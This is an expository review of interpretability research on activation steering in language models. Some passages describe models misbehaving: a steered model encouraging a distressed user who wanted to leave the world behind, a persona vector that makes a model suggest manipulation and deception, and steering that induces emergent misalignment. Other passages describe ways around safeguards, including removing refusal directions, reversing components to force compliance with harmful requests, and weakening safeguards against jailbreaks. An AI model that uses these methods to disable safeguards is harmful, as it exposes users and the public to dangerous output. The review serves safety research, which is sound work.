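- K-means sorts the differences into k groups and takes the average of each. With one group, this is the ordinary difference in means.
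- Singular value decomposition finds the directions along which the differences are largest.
- Principal components analysis does the same after subtracting the average difference.

Subtracting the average can discard the most useful direction. In the formality example, the two differences are (5, 2) and (1, 6). Singular value decomposition gives a first direction of about (0.55, 0.84), nearly the same as r̂. Principal components analysis first subtracts the average, (3, 4), which leaves (2, −2) and (−2, 2), so it returns (1, −1), the direction along which the two differences vary. This is almost perpendicular to r̂, and steering usually needs the direction the differences share.

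### One direction for safety, more than five for the rest

In both models, refusal learned in safety training could be steered with a single direction. One direction induced refusal almost as well as several, and removing one was enough to suppress refusal of harmful requests. K-means and singular value decomposition gave effective directions for both models. Principal component analysis worked for Qwen but not for Llama, possibly because it had subtracted the average difference.

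Wang and colleagues infer that different directions can give comparable control. The best evidence for this is the success of principal components analysis on Qwen. The agreement between K-means and singular value decomposition is weaker evidence, because their first directions are often nearly identical, as in the formality example.

For general refusal in Llama, adding K-means directions stopped helping after about three, but removing even five did not suppress refusal in any of the four test settings. In Qwen, removing directions changed refusal but made many responses incoherent. The safety directions also did little to suppress general refusal in either model.

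The safety directions may partly represent harmfulness, since the pairs used to find them differed in whether the request was harmful. That would explain the last result, because a question about nuclear fusion contains little harmfulness to remove. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes supporting evidence from Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A model could stop refusing while its activations still represented the request as harmful.

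The tests used only 50 harmless questions for adding the behaviour and 50 prompts for each of the four removal settings, with three responses to each. A score of 90% would have a margin of error of roughly 5 to 8 points, depending on how similar the three responses to a prompt tend to be. The tests could easily have missed a second direction that improved control by a few points, so "one-dimensional" means only that any further gain was too small for them to detect.

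The count is less certain in Qwen. Removing three or five directions made the text less coherent for both kinds of refusal, and the scores fell because incoherent responses count as failures. For removal, the claim that control levels off after one direction is therefore based on comparing one direction with two. The damage also suggests that the larger subspaces contained directions the model needs for other purposes, which is evidence against treating them as modules.

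The failure with general refusal is also hard to interpret because, although steering a behaviour with one direction shows that one is enough, five better directions might still succeed where these five failed. The directions came from 200 examples in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the later ones are probably noisier than the first.

The general directions also came from the last token of a completed response. By then the model has refused or helped, so the activations may reflect the text it has just written more than whatever led it to refuse. The safety directions came from the end of the prompt, before the model had responded. This difference might account for part of the gap between the two kinds of refusal. A fairer comparison would take both sets of directions from the same point and test more than two small models.

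### A cone of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues had already challenged the idea of a single refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), they searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They wanted directions that increased refusal steadily when added and reduced it when removed, while leaving responses to harmless requests nearly unchanged.

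They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has these properties. The regions are cones, made up of all the combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular directions and none of the λs is negative. In two dimensions, the cone of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the quarter of the plane between them. It includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (1, −1), whose negative part could work against refusal.

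Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, particularly in small models, so a five-dimensional cone doesn't necessarily provide five equally good controls.

Perpendicular directions may still depend on each other. Suppose an activation is (3, 2) and the next layer adds the first number to the second, giving (3, 5). If someone removes the first direction before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 2) and the layer leaves it unchanged, so the amount along the second direction is 2 instead of 5. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction in the earlier layers of Gemma 2 weakened a perpendicular one in later layers.

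They therefore set a stricter standard, under which two directions are independent only if removing either one leaves the other's strength in the activations unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions approximately met this standard. Each was usually less effective than the last, but removing them together had a larger effect than removing one. Some inputs also changed the strength of one of these directions, so ordinary text can affect it and it isn't merely an artefact of the search.

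### Why several good directions are a problem for modules

These findings and those of Wang and colleagues can both be right, even though they appear to contradict each other. Suppose, for example, that a model refuses whenever x₁ + x₂ is greater than 5, that a harmful request produces the activation (4, 4), and that a harmless one produces (0, 0).

| Request | Intervention | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
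| Harmful | None | 8 | Refuses |
| Harmful | Remove x₁ | 4 | Answers |
| Harmful | Remove x₂ | 4 | Answers |
| Harmless | None | 0 | Answers |
| Harmless | Add 6 to x₁ | 6 | Refuses |
| Harmless | Add 6 to x₂ | 6 | Refuses |

Either direction, or any direction between them, can both induce and suppress refusal. A second direction adds nothing, so the steering dimensionality (the number of directions needed) is one, even though the directions that work form a two-dimensional cone. Wang and colleagues measured the steering dimensionality, while Wollschläger and colleagues measured the dimension of the cone.

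This is the same redundancy as in the two-finger task. Someone who tested only x₁ would find it sufficient and necessary for refusal and might call it the refusal module. They would then wrongly predict that changing x₂ has no effect on refusal.

A single module later in the network may still respond to the total. In that case x₁ and x₂ are two of its inputs, and steering along either one doesn't reveal where the module is. In the example, the two directions pass the independence test because removing x₁ leaves x₂ unchanged, even though a single total determines the outcome. Directions that pass the test could therefore belong to separate mechanisms or feed into the same one.

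Two directions that both affect refusal can disturb a model's other behaviour by different amounts. Wollschläger and colleagues compared the ordinary difference in means with a direction from their search, using TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 61.1 to 52.8 when they removed the difference in means, but only to 56.7 when they removed the other direction. If both directions acted on the same isolated module, we would expect the side effects to be similar and small.

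*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, refusals of tasks the model can't perform and refusals of requests that are too vague. The directions differed, and the safety-related ones were more similar to one another than to the rest. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing requests the model should refuse and refusing ones it should answer. The paper attributes this to a core of features shared by all refusals, plus others that affect how the model words each kind. Removing a direction left other refusal components in place.

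### Personality traits as directions

A model's character can vary in many ways besides its tendency to refuse. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to control individual traits. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the method starts from a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). Another language model writes instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The model being studied answers questions under each set of instructions, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations on the two sets of answers.

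Adding more of the vector gradually strengthens the trait. In Lambert's illustration with a vector for "evil", a strength of 0.5 makes the model's advice slightly less ethical, while a strength of 1.5 makes the model suggest manipulation and deception. How far the model's activations lie along the vector at the end of a prompt also predicts how strongly the answer will express the trait, so developers could use a persona vector to detect a change in character before the model writes anything.

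Several persona vectors together can set a whole personality. *PERSONA* (2026) steers with a weighted sum of ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). According to Lambert, trait scores rose almost linearly with steering strength for nine of the ten. The "outgoing" and "solitary" vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.84), while vectors from different dimensions were close to perpendicular.

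The five traits come from a theory of human personality, so their number doesn't show how many independent traits the model has. Steering one trait can also change another. When *PERSONA* steered a model towards nervousness, carelessness changed by 18% as much as nervousness did. Adding the "inventive" and "outgoing" vectors together raised extraversion by 1.13 points but openness by only 0.20.

Researchers disagree about whether traits have independent directions. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found structured correlations between its trait directions, for example between agreeableness and openness. Forcing all the directions to be perpendicular made steering substantially weaker, so the paper did this only for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The part that two directions share may help produce both traits, in which case removing it would make each vector more distinct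 but less effective. The same trade-off arises with muscle patterns that share muscles.

A direction can also be better for detecting a trait than for changing it. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a finding by Frising and Balcells that Big Five directions are effective for detecting traits but weaker for steering. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that the direction along which activations varied most had no apparent relation to how strongly a model expressed a trait.

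Controlling a behaviour through weights can require far more than a few directions. Lambert describes work by Ye and colleagues, who isolated each persona by switching off up to 60% of the connections in each layer, choosing those that mattered least to that persona. At least 40% of the connections in each layer remained in use. A persona that one vector can bring out may therefore still depend on much of the network, just as TinyLoRA's 13 numbers depend on billions of fixed weights.

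### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the main dimensions of character without choosing the traits in advance. They asked three models to play 275 roles, such as a debugger, a bard, a ghost and a hive, and recorded 1,200 responses for each role. They then averaged the activations for each role and applied principal component analysis to the averages.

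| Model | Components for 70% of variance between roles | Same, using 240 traits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | 7 |

The counts are small compared with the thousands of dimensions in each model, but they depend on the list of characters and on the 70% threshold. Llama needed 19 components for roles but only 7 for traits. The components accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in ordinary chat responses, and the rest probably reflects content and grammar.

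The first component was similar in all three models. It ran from roles such as evaluator and reviewer to roles such as bard, ghost and trickster. The models' default character, the helpful assistant, was close to the evaluator end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default character minus the average for all the roles.

The axis probably originates in the pretraining text. Steering two base models along it produced more descriptions of helpful people, such as therapists and consultants. Gemma's main components were also nearly the same before and after it was trained as an assistant, although this comparison used responses written by the trained version, which would make the results more alike.

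Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity. When Lu and colleagues asked Qwen to act as a debugger and then asked its name, it normally replied that it was a language model called Qwen. When steered, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience. Strong steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style. Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful answers to prompts that ask a model to play a harmful character.

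Models can also drift along the axis without being steered. They stayed close to the assistant in simulated conversations about coding, but moved away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own consciousness. In one conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a user who wanted to leave the world behind.

To prevent this drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value τ for the amount along the axis. If v is the axis scaled to length 1, the rule is

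h′ = h − v × min(v · h − τ, 0)

If v · h is at least τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Otherwise, the rule adds just enough of v to reach τ. With the formality direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 3, the activation (2, 1) has a component of 2 along v, so the rule adds one unit of v to give (2.6, 1.8), which has a component of 3. An activation whose component is already 7 stays as it is. This avoids the weakness of adding the same vector regardless of the current activation.

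The method, called activation capping, reduced harmful responses to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is good evidence that one direction can give useful and fairly selective control. However, the researchers chose the layers and the value of τ partly by their results on these same tests, so the figures may be somewhat too favourable. The prompts had originally succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of at least 26%.

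Lu and colleagues found the first principal component as effective as the axis for their interventions. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.71 at each model's middle layer, so they could be almost 45 degrees apart.

A single axis also leaves out most of what distinguishes one character from another. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play various roles, measured its position on the axis, and then gave it a harmful request. The further Qwen was from the assistant, the more often it tended to give a harmful answer, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. The axis can help keep a model in its usual role, but determining which character replaces that role would take other dimensions.

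## Curved representations and the side effects of steering

Adding a steering vector moves a model's activations in a straight line. This suits a concept that varies along a line, as formality might. But the days of the week repeat, and no straight line can keep all seven in order while also keeping Sunday next to Monday. A straight path from one day to another therefore passes through activations the model doesn't have on ordinary text. Later layers are also far more sensitive to some directions than to others, so a small part of a steering vector can spoil its effect. Both problems may help explain why steering often has more side effects than asking for the same behaviour in a prompt.

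### Days of the week on a circle

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, giving one point per day. The seven points lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Other researchers had already found this circle, but Wurgaft and colleagues found a second one in the model's output probabilities. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the remaining probability to nearby days such as Thursday and Saturday, so neighbouring days have similar outputs.

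A straight path between two days leaves the circle. If the days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and Thursday at 154 degrees, Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22), near the centre. It is between 0.8 and 1.2 from every day, whereas a point on the circle is never more than 0.45 from the nearest day. Averaging the two angles instead gives 77 degrees, or (0.22, 0.97), which is on the circle between Tuesday and Wednesday.

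The angle also changes unevenly along the straight path. Measured from the centre of the circle, it changes by 36 degrees over the first 40% of the path, 82 degrees over the next 20%, and 36 degrees over the last 40%. The path passes the angles for both Tuesday and Wednesday in the middle 20%, where it is furthest from the circle.

The circle spans two directions, but one number, the angle, is enough to specify a day. Counting directions can therefore overestimate how many controls a curved concept needs.

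### Steering along the curve

If h₀ and h₁ are the average activations for two days, straight-line steering replaces the model's activation with

h(t) = (1 − t) h₀ + t h₁

and t runs from 0 to 1. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the averages, after reducing the activations to 64 principal components, and applied the same formula to positions along the curve:

h(t) = s((1 − t) u₀ + t u₁)

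Here u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two days, and s converts a position into an activation. This method is called manifold steering, since a manifold is a curve or a curved surface of any dimension.

Manifold steering from Monday to Thursday shifted the model's answer smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. Straight-line steering made the probability jump between non-adjacent days. Near the midpoint, words unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any single day. The table shows how far, over the whole path, the steered outputs strayed from a curve fitted to the model's ordinary outputs.

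| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, manifold steering stayed 2.8 times closer to the model's ordinary outputs. Both paths start and end at the same activations, so the gain occurs only at the points in between. It helps someone who wants an intermediate result, such as an age between 36 and 91, but makes no difference if the goal is only to replace Monday with Thursday.

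The researchers also worked backwards, searching for activations that would move the outputs along their natural curve. The resulting paths followed the curve in activation space better than a straight line did. For days of the week, the paths had an R² of 0.77 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The search covered only 32 of the 64 components used to fit the curve, which probably made agreement more likely.

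A curved surface can also provide separate controls. In another task, the model read a random walk on a 5-by-5 grid whose squares were named with arbitrary words, and its activations came to form a curved sheet. Moving the activations along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted row with little effect on the column, and moving them along the other did the reverse. The module claim requires this kind of effect, although the researchers had built the two dimensions into the task.

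The method also worked on a small video model that predicts the next frame of a game where a car must climb out of a valley. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. Straight-line steering blurred the car or put it in an ambiguous place, then made it jump to its destination. The distance between two outputs correlated at 0.99 with the distance between their activations along the curve, but at only 0.06 with the straight-line distance. The frames are better evidence than these correlations, because the researchers calculated the car's "output" position from the activations themselves.

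In all these tasks, the researchers knew the order of the days, letters or positions in advance and used it to fit the curve. Nobody can list the states of refusal or sycophancy like this, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave such concepts to future work. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary of the research, acknowledges that straight-line steering works when a concept lies on a line.

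*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) also avoids adding a vector. It rotates the activations within a fixed plane that contains the refusal direction, which leaves their length unchanged. Vu and Nguyen argue that direction matters more than length because many models rescale the activations before each attention and MLP step. In one example, a Qwen model asked to create a hoax website refused at 20 degrees, described a fictional example at 100, complied more directly at 200, and at 300 condemned the idea but offered to help with a responsible website. These answers don't fit neatly on a single scale from refusal to compliance. But one example can't establish that refusal forms a circle, and the method chooses its plane in advance instead of fitting a curve.

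### Sharp and flat directions

A steering vector can also go wrong because of how later layers respond to parts of it. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for the most disruptive parts. They started with a loss that is low when the model gives a high probability to a word typical of the intended behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment or the "I" in "I can't help with that" for refusal. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector. It measures curvature, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the vector changes.

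Small changes to the vector along a sharp direction, where the curvature is large, can cause large swings in behaviour that differ from one prompt to the next, while changes along a flat direction have small but consistent effects.

For example, suppose there are two directions with curvatures of 100 and 1, and the steering vector is (0.2, 0.98). Its squared length is 0.04 + 0.96 = 1, so the sharp direction holds 4% of it. The curvature along the whole vector is

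100 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.96 = 4.96

and the sharp direction contributes 4 of that, or 81%. Removing it leaves (0, 0.98), which points in almost the same direction as before (the cosine similarity is 0.98) but has a curvature of only 1.

Azizi and colleagues tested this in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They defined the sharp part of a vector as its component along the 15 sharpest of several thousand directions. In the usual difference-in-means vectors, this part made up 1% to 5% of the squared length.

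Steering along the sharp part alone reversed the intended behaviour on 53% to 100% of prompts, across 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer. Random directions also failed on 60% to 86% of prompts in most conditions, so this result is less decisive than it seems. The high failure rate for random directions may be because a prompt counted as a reversal whenever a word typical of the opposite behaviour was more likely than the target word, which can happen without any steering. The results near 100% are stronger evidence. In Llama, for example, the sharp part worked against refusal on every prompt at all three layers.

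Removing the sharp part gives clearer evidence. The standard vector was meant to make models refuse more harmful requests, but it lowered Qwen's refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. Without its sharp part, the vector raised the rate to between 88% and 98%. In one test, removing only the sharpest direction raised refusal from 44% to 90%. The corrected vector beat the standard one in all 25 tests on freely written text, which covered refusal, sentiment and sycophancy. Each test used only 50 responses, and some of the rates depend on the scoring method. For instance, Mistral's refusal rate on harmful requests without steering was 12% when scored by a keyword search but 52% when scored by a language model.

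A component with a few percent of a vector's squared length can therefore determine whether steering strengthens or weakens a behaviour. The effect is small at the first word but grows as the model continues from its own text. As in the simulated legs, variance does not identify the directions that matter. The 15 sharpest directions overlapped with the first 15 principal components of the activations about as little as two random sets of directions would.

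The small components of the legs' muscle signals were useful, however, whereas Azizi and colleagues regard the sharp directions as noise. They tried to make models comply with harmful requests by reversing the sharp part. Qwen fully complied only 2% of the time and often became incoherent, as it would if the sharp part were noise. Llama refused every request. The unreversed sharp part had worked against refusal in Llama, so it looks more like a direction that controls refusal but has the wrong sign in the steering vector than like noise.

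### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

A user who wants a model to behave differently can simply ask it to, or fine-tune it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these options with steering on hundreds of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method had to work a concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for its use of the concept (C), its relevance to the instruction (I) and its fluency (F), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

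3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, as when a response is fluent and about the bridge but doesn't address the question.

Prompting was the best method for steering two Gemma 2 models, followed by fine-tuning. Features from sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple difference in means, even though the concepts came from a list of such features. The difference in means was among the best methods for detecting a concept, but not for steering towards it. Similarly, some personality directions are better for detecting a trait than for changing it.

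Later work narrowed the gap. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled examples to select sparse autoencoder features and came close to the benchmark's fine-tuning score. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a form of steering, since it also changes the activations of the tokens that follow it. The size of that change varies from token to token, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount everywhere, like a muscle synergy recruited at constant strength. Training a model to adjust the steering strength at each token gave results that compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. Prompting remained better on a test of more complex instructions, which a single direction could not represent.

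AxBench measures only two side effects, irrelevance and poor fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerScope, a broader suite that also tests language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). The paper compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights.

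Any activation steering method that expressed the target concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. The table shows changes in the smaller model's ratings, which range from 0 to 2. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
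| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Trained direction, strength set at each token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Trained direction from AxBench | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The difference in means looks especially poor, since it reduced relevance and fluency by nearly as much as it increased the concept. Methods that calculate a direction without training generally had the worst trade-offs. One of these methods rotates activations, so preserving their length doesn't seem to be enough to avoid side effects.

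The third method in the table applies the token-by-token strengths from *Steer Like the LLM* in every layer. It made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it also reduced the relevance of the model's answers more. It worsened scores on eleven measures of side effects by an average of 11% of each measure's range in the smaller model and 12% in the larger one.

Yang and colleagues still see a use for steering, because its strength is adjustable and its effect can exceed what their prompts achieved. Side effects generally grow with strength, so a moderate setting may suit someone who needs only part of the effect. Some weak interventions improved scores on unrelated tests. Reversing the direction removed or reversed these gains, which suggests that the concepts share directions with other abilities. Though welcome, these gains are still side effects that a cleanly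 separate module would not produce.

SteerScope also left out promising methods such as manifold steering and Lu and colleagues' activation capping. Capping has fewer opportunities to do damage because it changes only activations below a threshold. Both benchmarks used fairly small models from 2024, and steering may compare differently with prompting in larger or newer ones.

### Steering a model into misalignment

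Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that a steering vector can transfer this effect to a model that hasn't had the fine-tuning.

They fine-tuned a copy of each model on insecure code, gave the original and the copy the same 6,000 programming requests, and averaged the differences between their activations. Then they added the resulting vectors to the original model's activations in a few layers while it read a prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its answer. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful and coherent answer to the requests in StrongREJECT, a safety test that isn't about insecure code.

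| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

In all six models, steering did more harm than the fine-tuning it was derived from. The steered models also drifted into irrelevant code less often, so their harmful answers were easier to use.

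Steering produced the most harmful answers at a moderate strength. In a separate set of runs on the 27-billion-weight Qwen model, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% at a strength of 1 to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. The zero is not evidence that the model had become safe, because only 4 of its 313 answers at that strength were coherent enough to count. A moderate strength changes behaviour while keeping the text readable, which can be useful or harmful depending on whether the vector does what its user intends.

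The effect was low-dimensional, but one direction did not capture all of it. When Cao and colleagues restricted the vectors to subspaces of different sizes, harmful answers increased quickly over the first few dimensions and levelled off at about ten.

These vectors came from models trained on unsafe examples, and vectors from models trained on secure code did not have a comparable effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a vector for formality or cheerfulness would make a model malicious. The tests also used harmful requests, so the vectors may mainly have weakened refusal. In the original emergent misalignment research, models could still refuse such requests while giving disturbing answers to open-ended questions.

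Ordinary vectors can weaken safeguards too, according to other studies that Cao and colleagues cite. Korznikov and colleagues found that even random vectors can make models comply with more harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues found that jailbreaks succeeded more often when they steered models for harmless purposes, such as producing output in a fixed data format. Safety tests of the unsteered model would miss these effects, so Cao and colleagues recommend testing a model with its steering vectors switched on.

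## Models that correct themselves while being steered

A language model reads its own text as it writes, so it can react to the effects of steering. When researchers steer Llama 3.3 70B towards an irrelevant topic, in rare cases the model breaks off, writes something like "wait, that's not right" and returns to the question, even though the steering continues. A steering vector's effect therefore depends partly on how the model responds to it. Researchers can also adjust the steering strength while the model runs, based on measurements of its activations.

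### A question about probability

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. They steered each answer towards an unrelated concept by adding the same multiple of one sparse autoencoder feature at every token. They excluded features that were active in normal answers to the question. Where the features had labels, they also excluded the more abstract half, because steering with abstract features is hard for models to recognise as abnormal.

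Some features affect the text more strongly than others, so the researchers set the steering strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on the first attempt. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into attempts and scored them, counting a new attempt only where the steered model explicitly started again. A response counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

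In an example on McKenzie and colleagues' project page, Llama was asked how to calculate probability while being steered with a feature that represented lists of body positions. The response starts with a claim that the method depends on body position, and instructions to stand with feet together, lean forward and count how often one feels a "zap". After a similar passage about sitting, it continues "Wait, I made a mistake!", followed by an apology and an explanation that probability is a branch of mathematics that involves counting possible outcomes. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The steering still affected the second attempt, which included an irrelevant reference to a law of optics.

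### How often models recover

The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. About half of its restarts improved the answer.

| Condition | Responses with a restart | Responses with a recovery |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 0% |
| Steering | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, with an instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Steering, with 26 selected features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, with 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |

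No model restarted in any of the 7,892 trials without steering, so the steering must have caused the restarts. The type of vector made little difference, since vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a recovery rate of 3.6%. Instructing the model to stop and force itself back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic made restarts four times as common but no more likely to succeed. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often without improving its success rate.

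The other four models, Llama 3.1 8B and three versions of Gemma 2, recovered in under 1% of responses. McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether this is due to the models' size, architecture or training. They also steered the large Llama 41% of the way through its layers and the others between 48% and 62%, which left the large model more layers in which to counteract the steering. Larger models may also resist steering in other ways. In the forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, the larger models became incoherent before steering could make them give a wrong answer.

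The recovery rate counts even a rise from 10 to 12 points, but it excludes cases where the model returns to the question without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge to detect these silent recoveries, but it was unreliable. A human gave an average score of only 3.3 to responses that the judge had rated 8 or more out of 10.

The results may not apply to steering for safety either. McKenzie and colleagues warn that a model could resist helpful as well as malicious steering, but they tested neither. They also preferred concrete features, which excluded many behaviours that developers might want to steer, such as declining a request politely. Models may resist steering towards abstract behaviours less often if they find it harder to recognise.

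### What starts a recovery and what sustains it

A steered model might restart its answer because it detects something unusual in its activations or because it reads its own off-topic text. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers and had an unsteered copy of Llama continue them as if they were its own. The copy restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, the model restarted in 2% to 3% of responses to the same questions, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering seems to make restarts rarer and less successful.

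The next question is how the model stays on topic after a restart while the steering continues. On-topic text makes more on-topic text likely, so the restart might only need to supply the first few sentences. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 recoveries by scoring the text that the steered model produced in three situations:

- With no earlier text to build on, it scored 8.7.
- After an on-topic passage as long as the text that followed the original restart, it scored 30.4.
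- The text that the model had actually written after restarting scored 54.5.

The on-topic passage raised the score by 21.8 points and the real recovery raised it by 45.8, so recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model's own correction may guide it better than a generic passage does, or that restarting may activate mechanisms inside the model that counteract steering.

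Selection could also explain part of the gap. The 447 responses were chosen because they had improved, whereas the continuations of the on-topic passages included both successes and failures. If recovery after a restart were partly luck, choosing only the successful cases would raise their average score even without a special mechanism in the model. A fairer test would regenerate the text after each restart several times and include every result.

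### Twenty-six features

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in self-correction. They paired each question with either its own answer or the answer to another question, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two cases. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced recoveries by 27%. Setting random features with similar activity to zero did not reduce recoveries, and first attempts scored about the same in every condition.

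This effect is selective, as the module claim requires, but modest, since nearly three-quarters of the recoveries remained. The features are also a mixed group. Some have labels such as "Document structure and formatting tokens", and around half were no more active on off-topic answers than on correct ones.

The effect is less certain on 20 new questions. The recovery rate was 5.0% with the 26 features intact, 3.8% with them removed, and 2.9% with only eight of them removed. Each condition had about 240 responses, so these rates represent 12, 9 and 7 recoveries, and the differences could easily be due to chance. McKenzie and colleagues claim only that the features contribute to self-correction, not that they form a complete circuit for it.

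### Noticing an injected concept

Restarts can depend on the text alone, but other experiments test whether a model can detect steering before its text reveals it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released by Anthropic in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) made vectors for 50 random words. The vector for "bread", for example, was the model's activation after "Tell me about bread" minus its average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added a vector, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

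A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the vectors also didn't make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

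It matters whether the model reports an injection before or after writing the injected word, because a model that writes the word first could have noticed the problem by reading its own text. In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then wrote that the ocean remained calm. In another, after an injection of "amphitheaters" at a late layer, it began to deny the injection, wrote the word, and only then said that something was odd. This late report resembles the restarts in Llama.

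*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on the largest open Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 models. At the layers where each model did best, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of usable responses and Llama in 32%. Neither reported one in trials without an injection (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and 75% of the wrong concepts Qwen named were "apple". The models could apparently detect that something was unusual without identifying what it was.

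Part of the detection rate reflects a tendency to say yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at one of the better layers, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of responses. It reported real injections more often than that at the same layer, so the bias doesn't explain all of those reports.

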